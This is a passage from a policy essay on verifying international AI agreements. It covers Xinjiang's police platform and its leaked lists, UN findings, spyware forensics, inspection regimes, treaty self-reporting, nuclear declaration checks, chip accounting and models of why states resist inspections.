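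A ban on certain uses of AI might not cover the system if it only applies fixed rules. A police researcher who worked on a similar system in Kashgar, in the south of the region, gave the example of a villager who usually buys 5 kilos of fertiliser and suddenly buys 15. A program could catch this with a fixed rule that flags anyone who triples their usual purchase, or with a model trained on millions of purchases. The officer would receive the same alert either way, so a leaked alert would not show which method produced it. The government could say that its lists came from an ordinary database, much as the Israeli army said of Lavender. Negotiators could avoid arguing over the method by banning any automated selection of people for arrest, but they would then need exceptions for ordinary police software, such as a program that looks up stolen cars.

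### Lists that connect the software to detentions

In November 2019 ICIJ published the China Cables, a set of leaked documents that included four secret bulletins about the platform from June 2017. According to ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds lost their liberty. (The figures may not be exact. In the English translation, the numbers flagged in the four prefectures add up to 24,612.)

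This evidence connects software to its consequences much more directly than any that has emerged from Gaza. It still doesn't show how much the software mattered, because officials might have detained most of the people whose names they received, whatever the source. The bulletin told them to treat anyone they could not check as an especially serious risk.

A rough comparison suggests that being flagged made detention more likely. The UN human rights office (OHCHR 2022) cites estimates that 10 to 20% of minority adults in some counties were in some form of detention at some point in 2017 and 2018, far below the two-thirds rate among flagged people. However, the police also entered their own suspicions into the platform, so they may have detained some of the people it flagged anyway.

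Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed another leak, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. It records why officials detained each person and in which batch the platform had picked them out. One woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, is listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls in March 2017 from a foreign number, and when Human Rights Watch called that number, it reached her sister.

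Other checks suggested that the list was genuine. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 names as close relatives. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the list, 14 led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. These checks confirm who was on the list but don't establish why they were listed. The list gives only the reasons officials wrote down, some of which they may have found afterwards.

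An official who had worked with the platform gave Human Rights Watch grounds for that suspicion. At first, the official said, police arrested people for things like spreading terrorist videos. Later each area had a quota, so officers arrested drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. By mid-2018 officials were tired of the work. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields, and when he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine.

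People reviewed the platform's alerts throughout, but the quotas and leading questions did not amount to a careful check. As in Gaza, the state would probably have complied, at least on paper, with a rule that required only human approval.

The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) describes a third leak, a 52-gigabyte police database from Urumqi, the regional capital. The database includes reports of what officers did after an alert. In one case, the platform ordered an investigation of a WeChat group that offered free travel. Police picked up one man, who had never heard of the group. They wrote that they had no suspicions about him but still confiscated his phone and had somebody watch his household, apparently because of his eldest sister's religious activities.

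Much of the surveillance documented in the database did not require AI. At checkpoints, officers plugged people's phones into devices that compared the files with a list of banned items. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that more than 1,000 different files on about 1,400 residents' phones matched the police's master list, and 57% of these files appeared to be common religious material, such as readings from the Quran. A ban on AI surveillance might not have applied to any of these searches.

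It also took a long time to learn who had written the software. A CETC subsidiary supplied the platform, but the Urumqi database came from a reporting tool by a private company, Landasoft. The Associated Press did not publish its investigation into American suppliers, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), until September 2025. According to The Tribune, the reporters spent three years on tens of thousands of documents, including more than 20,000 leaked Landasoft emails. They found that Landasoft had copied IBM's i2 software as the basis for a predictive policing platform, which tagged hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists (reported in The Denver Gazette). IBM says it ended its relations with Landasoft in 2014. Because software from several companies was in use, even a genuine list of names may not show whose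 program produced it.

### Evidence about the camps alone

Satellite images were some of the strongest evidence of large-scale detention. They showed new compounds with high walls, watchtowers and internal fences across the region. One detention centre near Urumqi grew from 40 buildings in 2018 to 92 in 2020. The Chinese government disputed some researchers' reading of the images, but it could not easily hide the buildings. The images provide no evidence about the software, though, because the camps would look the same if police had identified every inmate through reports from neighbours.

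OHCHR interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities there since 2016. Those who had been in the training centres described armed guards, no access to a lawyer and stays of between two and 18 months. Some learned that they were there for travelling abroad or downloading WhatsApp. Others heard only that they were on a list, or that the police had a quota to fill. Most detainees probably saw no more of the platform's work than this mention of a list.

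### The UN's finding and China's reply

OHCHR had sought access to Xinjiang since 2018. Three years later the High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, still had no progress to report, according to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*. OHCHR sent China a detailed request for data in March 2021 and received no formal response. Bachelet visited the region in May 2022 but said the trip was not an investigation. The assessment therefore relied on the interviews, satellite images, the government's laws and statistics, and leaked documents. OHCHR did not base any finding on a leaked document alone.

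UN investigators usually ask whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that something happened, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. OHCHR used similar language in its assessment, published on 31 August 2022. It said it was "reasonable to conclude" that large-scale arbitrary detention had taken place, at least from 2017 to 2019. It added that this might amount to crimes against humanity, but it could not confirm how many people the authorities had detained.

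OHCHR was more careful about the software. It wrote that leaked documents "appear" to describe the platform and that, taken together, the evidence would "suggest" a pattern of invasive electronic monitoring that could lead to detention. It did not try to determine what kind of program chose the names. That was sensible for a human rights office, since the detentions were arbitrary whether a model, a rule or a clerk had selected the people. Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI would have had to find out how the names were chosen.

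Officials in one county were already learning to use the app in February 2017. That was a year before the first public report and five and a half years before the UN's finding. By the time of that finding, the government said it had closed the training centres in 2019, but OHCHR could not confirm this.

China "firmly opposed" the release of the assessment, according to The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position on the "OHCHR Assessment"*. In 2019, its embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news" and said the centres existed to prevent terrorism. When a UN committee that reviews states' periodic reports asked how many people were in the centres, the government replied that it could not say because people were always coming and going.

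Some official denials still gave investigators useful information. In April 2021 officials said they had checked 12,050 names in a public database of alleged victims and found that 10,708 belonged to real people, including 3,244 whom courts had convicted of terrorism or other crimes. This confirmed that many of the missing people were in prison, but officials did not release the names or the court decisions, so families could not find out which ones.

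On 6 October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council rejected a motion by Western governments to debate the assessment. Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022) reports that the vote was 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, and that it was only the second time a motion had been defeated in the council's 16 years. DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* (2022) notes that Chinese diplomats had lobbied against the motion. The vote was only on whether to discuss the findings, so it doesn't show that 19 governments thought the findings were wrong. If the members of an AI treaty vote on how to respond to violations, they could also vote not to pursue a finding, however good the treaty's inspectors are.

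### Why phone spyware is easier to trace

Investigators have exposed some other government surveillance much faster. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets its operator read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received two suspicious text messages containing a link and forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The researchers opened the link on their own phone and captured the spyware. About two weeks after the messages arrived, Apple fixed the flaws that Pegasus had exploited.

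Later versions of Pegasus could infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, but they still had to run on the phone. iPhones keep records of which programs have used the network, and Amnesty International found the names of Pegasus processes in these records, sometimes shortly after contact with a server linked to NSO. In 2021 Amnesty examined 67 phones whose numbers were on a leaked list of possible targets. It found signs of infection on 23 and signs of attempted infection on another 14. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in some cases because the owner had changed phones. Android phones keep fewer of the necessary records.

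Identifying who had used Pegasus was harder. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, so a trace of the spyware points to some government. Researchers usually have to infer which one from indirect clues, such as which servers the spyware contacted and who else its operators targeted.

An examination of Ms. T's phone would have found no such trace. It would have shown four calls from abroad, which is not unusual for someone with a sister in another country. The platform ran on police computers and analyzed data the authorities already had, so it did not need to change anything on her phone.

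Collecting the data can leave traces even when analysing it does not. Police reportedly forced Uyghurs to install Jingwang Weishi, an app that monitors the files on a phone, and an examiner could find that app. Finding it would prove that the police had been monitoring the phone, but not that a program had used the data to recommend an arrest. A state that gets enough information from cameras, banks and telephone companies may not need such an app.

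### Unannounced visits to places of detention

Since victims don't have the evidence, investigators would have to look for it on government premises. The nearest equivalent in human rights law to an arms inspection is a visit under the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture. The UN adopted the protocol in 2002, and more than 90 states have joined. China is a party to the convention but not to the protocol, which OHCHR recommended that it ratify.

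The protocol gives a UN subcommittee of 25 independent experts the right to visit any place where a member state holds, or might hold, people against their will. The subcommittee tells the government when it will come to the country, but it can arrive at a particular prison or police station without warning. Its members choose which cells to enter, and they can read the records and speak to detainees in private. A government may object to a visit only temporarily and for urgent reasons, such as a natural disaster or serious disorder at the site. Each state must also set up a national body that makes regular visits.

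Governments accept this access partly because the subcommittee keeps its findings confidential. It sends its report to the government and normally publishes it only if the government asks. But if the government releases part of the report, the subcommittee may publish the rest. If the government refuses to cooperate, the UN Committee against Torture can make a public statement or publish the report.

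Keeping findings confidential makes sense when the aim is to persuade a government to treat its prisoners better, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement, because the other parties need to know whether the inspected state is complying. Inspectors could perhaps tell the other parties only whether the state had passed, as in the designs for checking data centres, and give the details to the state alone.

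The subcommittee also can't force governments to let it in. It suspended visits to Azerbaijan in 2014, Ukraine in 2016, Rwanda in 2017 and Australia in 2022 because officials obstructed them, for example by refusing access to certain sites. It later completed the visits to Azerbaijan and Ukraine but abandoned the other two. It announces suspensions publicly, so other governments at least learn that something went wrong. But a suspension doesn't necessarily mean that the national government opposed the visit. In Australia the federal government had agreed to it, and mainly two state governments restricted access.

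### What a visit to a surveillance centre would need

A surveillance centre usually has no prisoners, so the protocol would not cover it. Inspectors would need a new mandate that goes well beyond a right to enter the building, because inside they would mostly see people looking at screens.

| What inspectors can do at a prison | What they would need at a surveillance centre |
|---|---|
| Enter any cell | Search the live system, wherever its servers are |
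| Interview prisoners and staff in private | Interview operators, programmers and people the system flagged |
| Read registers and medical files | Read the lists sent to police, and the rules or model that produced them |
| Arrive without warning | Arrive without warning at any office that receives the lists |

A surprise inspection would be less useful at headquarters than at a prison, because an operator might hide a database in ten minutes, far less time than guards would need to empty a prison. It would be much harder to remove the evidence from every place that used the results. One witness saw the platform's lists on a computer in a neighbourhood committee's office, and officials across Xinjiang carried the app on their phones. Inspectors might therefore learn more by visiting 20 local offices and comparing what they found with the records at headquarters.

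Investigators could also start at the prisons. To use invented figures, suppose they pick 100 detainees at random, trace each case back through the police files and find that software had flagged 60 of them. The share of all detainees flagged by software would then probably be between about 50% and 70%, which would be strong evidence of a large programme. As at a data centre, though, sampling would rarely detect a small violation, such as a police force using a model once to choose 50 dissidents.

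The files might also be false. In Xinjiang's records from 2018, officials said they had properly checked many villagers, and inspectors would have learned of the leading questions only by interviewing those officials in private. To prove that a particular model had selected somebody, inspectors would need saved versions of the model and its settings, as investigators of an airstrike would. Few police forces would keep these for years unless a treaty required it.

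Inspecting police databases would raise at least as big a privacy problem as inspecting data centres. The Urumqi database has close to 250 million rows, including private messages, bank records and reports from informants. A government could cite its citizens' privacy as a reason to keep inspectors out.

If a ban on using AI to select people for detention had existed in 2017, other governments could have made a fairly strong case against China once ICIJ published the bulletins on 24 November 2019. By then, almost two and a half years had passed since the week in which officials sent 15,683 people to the camps. Fifteen days after the bulletins were published, the head of Xinjiang's government announced that all the trainees had graduated. He could also have argued that a list produced by if-then rules was not AI, and nobody outside the system had the evidence to prove him wrong.

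## What states report about themselves

Outside investigators needed leaked files, defecting insiders and several years to learn how police in Xinjiang used software. Most treaties start with evidence that is much easier to obtain. Each party regularly reports to the others, or to a committee, on what it has done to comply. The first binding international treaty on AI also relies on such reports, but states can leave out the uses that foreign governments would worry about most.

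### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The preamble opposes the use of AI for repression, including arbitrary surveillance, but the treaty doesn't ban any particular use. Article 16 only requires each party to assess whether certain uses need a ban. Two parties could make opposite decisions about whether to ban the ranking of residents for arrest and both meet this requirement.

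Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference decides the format of the reports. It can also make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors, and the treaty sets no fixed interval between its meetings. Each party must also have its own oversight body. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), this can be part of a government body as long as it is independent enough to do its job.

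The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatures, including the United States, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three members still have to ratify. Switzerland plans to, but its government has scheduled the consultation on the necessary law for spring 2027, according to Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial intelligence*. Even if four more ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027, and the first reports might not arrive until 2029. China did not take part in the negotiations.

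### A report on an intelligence agency's surveillance

If the treaty were in force and the intelligence officer with the 100,000 files worked for one of the parties, that state's report could lawfully leave out the ranking. Article 3 does not require a party to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and it excludes national defence altogether. The state should still respect human rights law in its security work, but it doesn't have to tell the conference how it does so.

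The exception is meant to be narrow. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake. It also covers a system with both security and civilian purposes, to the extent that its users intend it for the civilian ones. In practice, each government would decide whether the exception applies to its own systems. A government that ranks people as possible terrorists will probably say that national security is at stake, and the other parties couldn't see the files to check.

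The definition of AI leaves another gap, because the explanatory report distinguishes AI from simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people. Much of the police platform in Xinjiang seemed to follow such rules, so a government with a similar system might not have to report it even if no security exception applied.

Reports on systems that are clearly covered may not reveal much either. A party has to describe the "activities undertaken" to apply the treaty, which could mean laws, training courses and complaints procedures. It might report that the data protection authority supervises its police software and handled 40 complaints last year. That could be true whether the police used the software to find stolen cars or to choose people for detention.

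The EU's report would have a similar gap. The EU will carry out the treaty mainly through the AI Act, which also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, according to the EU's legal text on joining the treaty, reproduced by EU Monitor. National security remains the responsibility of each member state. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and the 2024 edition listed more than 1,700, but intelligence agencies are exempt and the defence department does not have to list its individual uses.

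Israel signed the convention on its first day. If it ratifies, it could leave out both Lavender and Unit 8200's archive of phone calls.

Older human rights treaties cover intelligence work. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, and a committee of independent experts, the Human Rights Committee, questions governments about their reports on compliance. The report the United States submitted in December 2011 did not disclose that the National Security Agency was secretly collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the programme to reporters in June 2013, and in March 2014 the committee criticised American surveillance. The review let foreign experts ask about the programme publicly, but they knew to ask only because of the leak.

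### Late and missing reports

Many states don't report on time. In 2012 Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, found that states had met the deadline for only 16% of the reports due to human rights committees in 2010 and 2011. Even allowing an extra year, they had submitted only about a third. The committees already had a backlog, which would have been much longer if every state had reported on time. In 2013 the chairs of the committees expressed deep concern about late and missing reports and made the problem a standing item at their meetings, according to the United Nations (2018).

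The convention against racial discrimination requires states to report every two years, according to the United Nations' *Status of submission of reports by States Parties*. China combined four of these reports into one, dated 2017. When the convention's committee discussed it in August 2018, the mass detentions in Xinjiang were well under way, and members had to rely on outside sources to ask about them.

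A lack of money has since slowed the reviews. ISHR, a human rights group in Geneva, reported that six committees each had to cancel a session in 2025, which postponed at least 35 reviews. The Human Rights Committee was one of those affected, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). A 2024 United Nations report describes a proposed reform that would give every state a review on a predictable eight-year cycle. This would help governments and campaigners prepare, but a review might come years after the officer's list had led to arrests.

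### Whether reviews improve behaviour

Reporting may still be worthwhile if it leads governments to behave better. The strongest evidence that it does comes from the political scientists Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), they built a dataset of states' reports to the UN Committee against Torture and found that torture became less widespread as states went through the reporting process, allowing for other influences. Another of their studies found similar improvements in women's rights.

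The improvement built up gradually over repeated reviews. Researchers measure torture with indices derived mostly from the yearly reports of monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. A better score suggests that torture became less common, but it can't show how many fewer prisoners were tortured. The process is also slow, since states owe this committee a report every four years, and three further rounds take 12 years even if every report is on time.

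Creamer and Simmons think much of the effect comes from domestic politics. A review gives campaigners a date to prepare for, and many submit "shadow reports" that contradict the official one. Newspapers cover the hearing, and legislators cite the committee's findings. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), they add that officials may come to accept the committee's standards, ministries learn by having to collect the data, and the committee's conclusions gradually clarify the law.

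Other researchers have been much more sceptical of human rights treaties. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) covered 166 countries over nearly 40 years and found that those that ratified a treaty often behaved no better than those that didn't, and sometimes worse. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui's *Justice Lost!* (2007) focused on the most repressive governments and found that ratifying two major treaties mostly had no effect on them, even many years later.

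This disagreement is partly about measurement. Christopher Fariss (2014) argued that monitors now look harder for abuse and count more acts as abuse, so a country's score can stay flat while its behaviour improves. After correcting for this, Fariss found that states which had ratified the torture convention respected human rights more, not less. The sceptics also studied ratification, whereas Creamer and Simmons studied what happened when states took part in a treaty's reviews. Both could be right if ratification does little by itself and regular public questioning does more.

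Creamer and Simmons's result may arise because governments already reforming their prisons are more willing to report on them, and statistical controls can't fully rule that out. The effect also seems unlikely to carry over to secret uses of AI. Campaigners can write a shadow report on torture because former prisoners talk to them, but people whom a model has ranked for arrest may never learn that the model exists. The Council of Europe's AI treaty also has governments review one another, without a committee of independent experts.

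Even if reporting does lead states to improve over a decade, it doesn't amount to verification. A rival state wants to know whether an army is using AI to choose targets this year, and a long-term trend would do little to help it find out.

### Yearly declarations on germs and landmines

Arms control treaties ask for more specific facts. Since 1987, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations on subjects including high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual disease outbreaks. About 80 of some 180 parties sent one in 2018, and participation has since risen to slightly more than half. No treaty body checks whether the declarations are true.

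The Soviet Union took part in the declarations from the start while running an enormous biological weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines. Biopreparat's laboratories were real and some did civilian work, so naming them revealed little. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain and described it. In 1992 Russia submitted a declaration admitting that offensive work had gone on from 1946 until March of that year. A state could conceal a banned use of a general-purpose AI model in much the same way, by truthfully declaring the model and its civilian work and leaving out the rest.

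The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 requires yearly reports on how many anti-personnel mines a state has stockpiled, destroyed and kept for training, and on where mines are still in the ground. In a typical recent year, only about half of the parties have reported. But since 1999 a network of researchers has published an unofficial yearly study, the Landmine Monitor, which checks the official reports against evidence from mine-clearance teams, hospitals and journalists.

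Journalists and human rights groups have exposed at least one serious breach of the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2013 they documented mines that a Yemeni army unit had laid two years earlier, and that November Yemen's government admitted a violation. Mines can stay in the ground for decades, and the people they injure can show investigators where they were. Investigators would have far less evidence under a treaty on targeting software, which leaves no such traces.

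### How inspectors tested North Korea's declaration

In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first declaration of nuclear material. It reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors did not have to take this on trust. They wiped surfaces in the laboratory at Yongbyon where North Korea had handled the plutonium, and took samples of the plutonium and the waste. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, because the chemical process removes it. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, then decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so the share that has decayed after t years is

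1 − 2^(−t/14)

This comes to about 5% after one year, 9% after two and 14% after three, so the inspectors could measure the two substances to estimate when somebody had last purified a sample.

A single operation in 1990 should have left traces of one age. The samples instead indicated at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had presented, which suggested that more plutonium existed. Within months of receiving the declaration, the IAEA had strong evidence that it was false.

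The samples showed that North Korea's declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. Estimates ranged from grams to kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites that it believed held waste. North Korea refused, so the amount remained unknown. In March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

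### Checking a declaration of chips

The samples were useful because North Korea had declared an amount and a date, and because decaying plutonium kept its own record of the date. A declaration of AI chips also contains numbers that others could test. Nuclear inspectors keep running accounts of material, and chip inspectors could use the same arithmetic:

missing chips = last year's stock + purchases − certified destruction − this year's declared stock

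The sum would also include domestic production and exports. Suppose a state declared 200,000 H100s last year. Foreign suppliers have since sold it another 60,000, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 5,000. It should have 255,000 but now declares 240,000, so it must account for the other 15,000. At the speed used in the earlier examples, those chips could exceed MIRI's proposed ceiling for a training run in less than two days.

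Inspectors can also check electricity use. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 240,000 busy chips need 336 megawatts. If the declared sites draw 357 megawatts, the extra 21 megawatts could power the missing 15,000 chips, but less efficient cooling could also explain a 6% difference. If the missing chips were somewhere else, the declared sites would draw the expected 336 megawatts, and this check would not reveal them. The sales records are therefore the better test, although electricity use could help inspectors decide where to look.

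The first declaration would be the hardest to check, because chips smuggled in before the treaty would be missing from both the opening stock and the sales records. Chips also have no equivalent of americium, so even if inspectors found the missing 15,000, they might not be able to tell from the chips alone whether anyone had trained a model on them.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the UN Secretary-General, took a similar view in June 2025, concluding that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight and verification. It noted that the EU, the United States and China already have rules requiring AI developers to document and report on their systems. But it suggested that self-reporting could be an early step while engineers develop better hardware.

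The board also described a way to give each report a second source. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. Governments could use figures from these notifications in their own declarations and compare them with the chip company's records. This would work less well for a government that trains models on its own chips, because the state would be both developer and supplier. Developers could also rent chips in a country that had not joined.

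### Declarations that nobody can measure

A declaration about use may give outsiders no number to test. The table compares several statements that a state might make.

| Declaration | What others could compare it with | What a mismatch would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "We separated 90 grams of plutonium in 1990" | Samples of equipment, product and waste | Undeclared plutonium |
| "We have 240,000 AI chips" | Sales records, electricity use and a count on site | Hidden or smuggled chips |
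| "Our data centre runs only approved models" | Sealed records and reruns, if the treaty provides for them | Undeclared work at that site |
| "Our police follow the law on AI" | Complaints, court cases and shadow reports | Poor practice, but not necessarily a banned use |
| "We used no model to choose targets" | Statements by insiders, or leaked files | Somebody is wrong or lying |

An army could add figures to the last statement, for example by declaring that it carried out 12,000 strikes in a year and that an officer chose every target. Outsiders might roughly check the number of strikes by counting craters and explosions. But the number would be the same even if the army had used a model for 4,000 of the targets, so the count could not confirm that an officer chose each one. Sealed logs would settle the question only if the army had logged every recommendation the model made.

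The Israeli army's denial that it used AI to identify militants was one such statement. More than two years later, foreign governments still have to decide whether to believe the army or the officers who contradicted it, because they have nothing like a plutonium sample to test.

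## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nuclear inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration because they could wipe a surface, measure the residue and compare the result with a figure the government had already given them. In most of the AI cases, outsiders had no such figure, and the army or police force they suspected controlled the evidence they would have needed to examine. The table compares the cases on the five questions.

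| Case | What a rule forbids, or might | Trace | Who holds it | How it surfaces, and how soon | How sure outsiders can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training | Runs above 10^24 operations | Chips, buildings, power use, sales records | The state, but also foreign satellites and chip suppliers | Inspections and records, before a large run but perhaps after a small one | Fairly sure about 30,000 hidden chips, much less about 300 |
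| Approved work at data centres | Unapproved models or jobs | Sealed records of computations | The operator, while rivals hold the codes | Random checks, possibly after an agreed delay | Sure about large jobs, unsure about a few requests |
| Cloud and chatbot services | Mass surveillance | Bills, stored files, request logs | Often a foreign company | Leaks and company reviews, after more than three years for Unit 8200 | Fairly sure about the service, less about its purpose |
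| US military contracts | Surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare | Requests on classified networks | The customer | No evidence of a breach has surfaced | Very unsure |
| Targeting in Gaza | AI choosing people to attack | Scores, target files, logs | The army | Officers spoke to reporters nearly three years after first use | Fairly sure about the routine, unsure about any one strike |
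| Kargu-2 in Libya | Attacks without a person's order | Fragments, settings, control-station records | The forces that used it | A UN report about a year later | Sure about the drone's type, very unsure about autonomy |
| Police in Xinjiang | AI choosing people to detain | Lists, an app, police files | The police and many officials | Leaks, about two and a half years after the lists | Sure about the lists, unsure whether AI made them |
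| States' own reports | Depends on the treaty | Figures and statements | The reporting state | On a schedule, often late | Sure only where another source can test a figure |

### Size, custody and access on demand

The scale of a violation affects how hard it is to find at least as much as whether the rule covers training or use. Xinjiang's police platform was a use of software, but it involved so many officials that some of its files were likely to leak. Someone with 16 H100s in each of two basements could break MIRI's ceiling on training, and the basements would be about as hard to find as a laptop in a ministry. The two kinds of rule differ more in what an inspector must prove after finding something. Undeclared chips are a violation in themselves, whereas an inspector who finds a list of names still has to show how somebody compiled it.

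Evidence came fastest when the accused state didn't control it. After the strike on the school in Minab, the visible damage pointed to guided munitions within about a week, but reporters didn't get the Pentagon's evidence about software for nearly seven months.

Most of the evidence about use came from leaks and insiders, so outsiders could rarely check anything at a time of their choosing. Even nuclear inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) points out.

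The comparison is a little unfair to bans on use, since neither computing regime has been put into practice and no government has yet tried to cheat one. But it also favors those bans, because the table includes only episodes that were discovered. It leaves out any army that kept its software secret, so the typical delay is probably longer than in these cases.

### The Oxford ratings

Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement, now and after five years of serious effort.

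| Example agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies in computing systems and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data-centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

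These are judgements, not measured detection rates, and they rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The two about technology are that developers can split training between sites with little loss, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do. If both are true, a scheme has to cover small sites as well as large ones to work. Rahman's simulations suggest that the assumption about split training is too pessimistic for very large runs, but not for runs just above MIRI's ceiling.

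The other two assumptions are that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to govern even this work in detail. They most affect the rating for weapons, where almost any detail that proved compliance could also help an enemy.

The "yes" for data centres depends on the much more optimistic assumption that the leading states want to be able to check each other. If they did, Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and a broader system might take one to three years. Somebody would still have to build the neutral data centre and keep control of copies of the models.

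None of the rated examples bans using AI for a particular purpose, such as choosing people for arrest. The "yes" would apply to such a ban only if the forbidden work ran in a monitored data centre and could be recognised there as forbidden.

### Why a state may refuse to prove its innocence

Governments have faced this problem with weapons inspections for at least a century. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models two states, one of which could secretly arm while the other monitors it. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement). If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two states can't reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

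Leaving out the discount on future gains, a state has no reason to cheat secretly if

(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying.

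With S = 10, G = 40 and k = 2, in arbitrary units, the monitoring state must detect at least 50% of unfinished attempts if p is 20%, and at least 73% if p is 25%. If any inspections good enough to detect more than 60% would also expose the other state's air defences, a deal is possible when p is 20% but not when it is 25%.

A use ban fits this model badly. Coe and Vaynman assume that everybody learns of successful arming at once, so a state that cheats successfully still loses the reward. That seems reasonable for a new missile force, but a state can rank people for arrest in hours and others may never find out, in which case it keeps the reward. If 95% of attempts succeed before anyone could notice, even perfect detection of the rest puts only 5% of the reward at risk. The ban would then hold only if states had little to gain from breaking it.

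Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. To be sure that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had the job of concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence of guilt. If a government kept inspectors out of a command post, it would be equally hard to tell whether it was hiding AI or only protecting the post itself.

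The conflict between transparency and security isn't always this severe. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty allowed much narrower checks, including a sensor at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the 30 Americans who lived beside the factory and watched every truck that left. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their army objected to inspections more to hide its incompetence than to protect its strength.

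### A data centre and a command post

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later examined why inspections are riskier for some technologies than for others. They asked how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military and civilian versions apart, and how deeply it is embedded in the armed forces and the economy.

Battleships look nothing like cargo ships, so spies could check compliance with the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. Civilian and military nuclear plants look much alike, but inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's military, so many states tolerate inspectors inside them. By the late 1970s, military and civilian satellites were hard to tell apart, and inspecting them would have exposed other military secrets. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the talks failed. Across 24 technologies,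 Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on those with both problems, and they expect AI to have both.

A data centre can resemble either a nuclear plant or the satellites, depending on what inspectors check. If they only count the chips, they learn little beyond how much computing power a state has, so the site resembles a nuclear plant. If they check what the chips are doing, it is more like the satellites, because the same machines may serve hospitals, weapons designers and spies.

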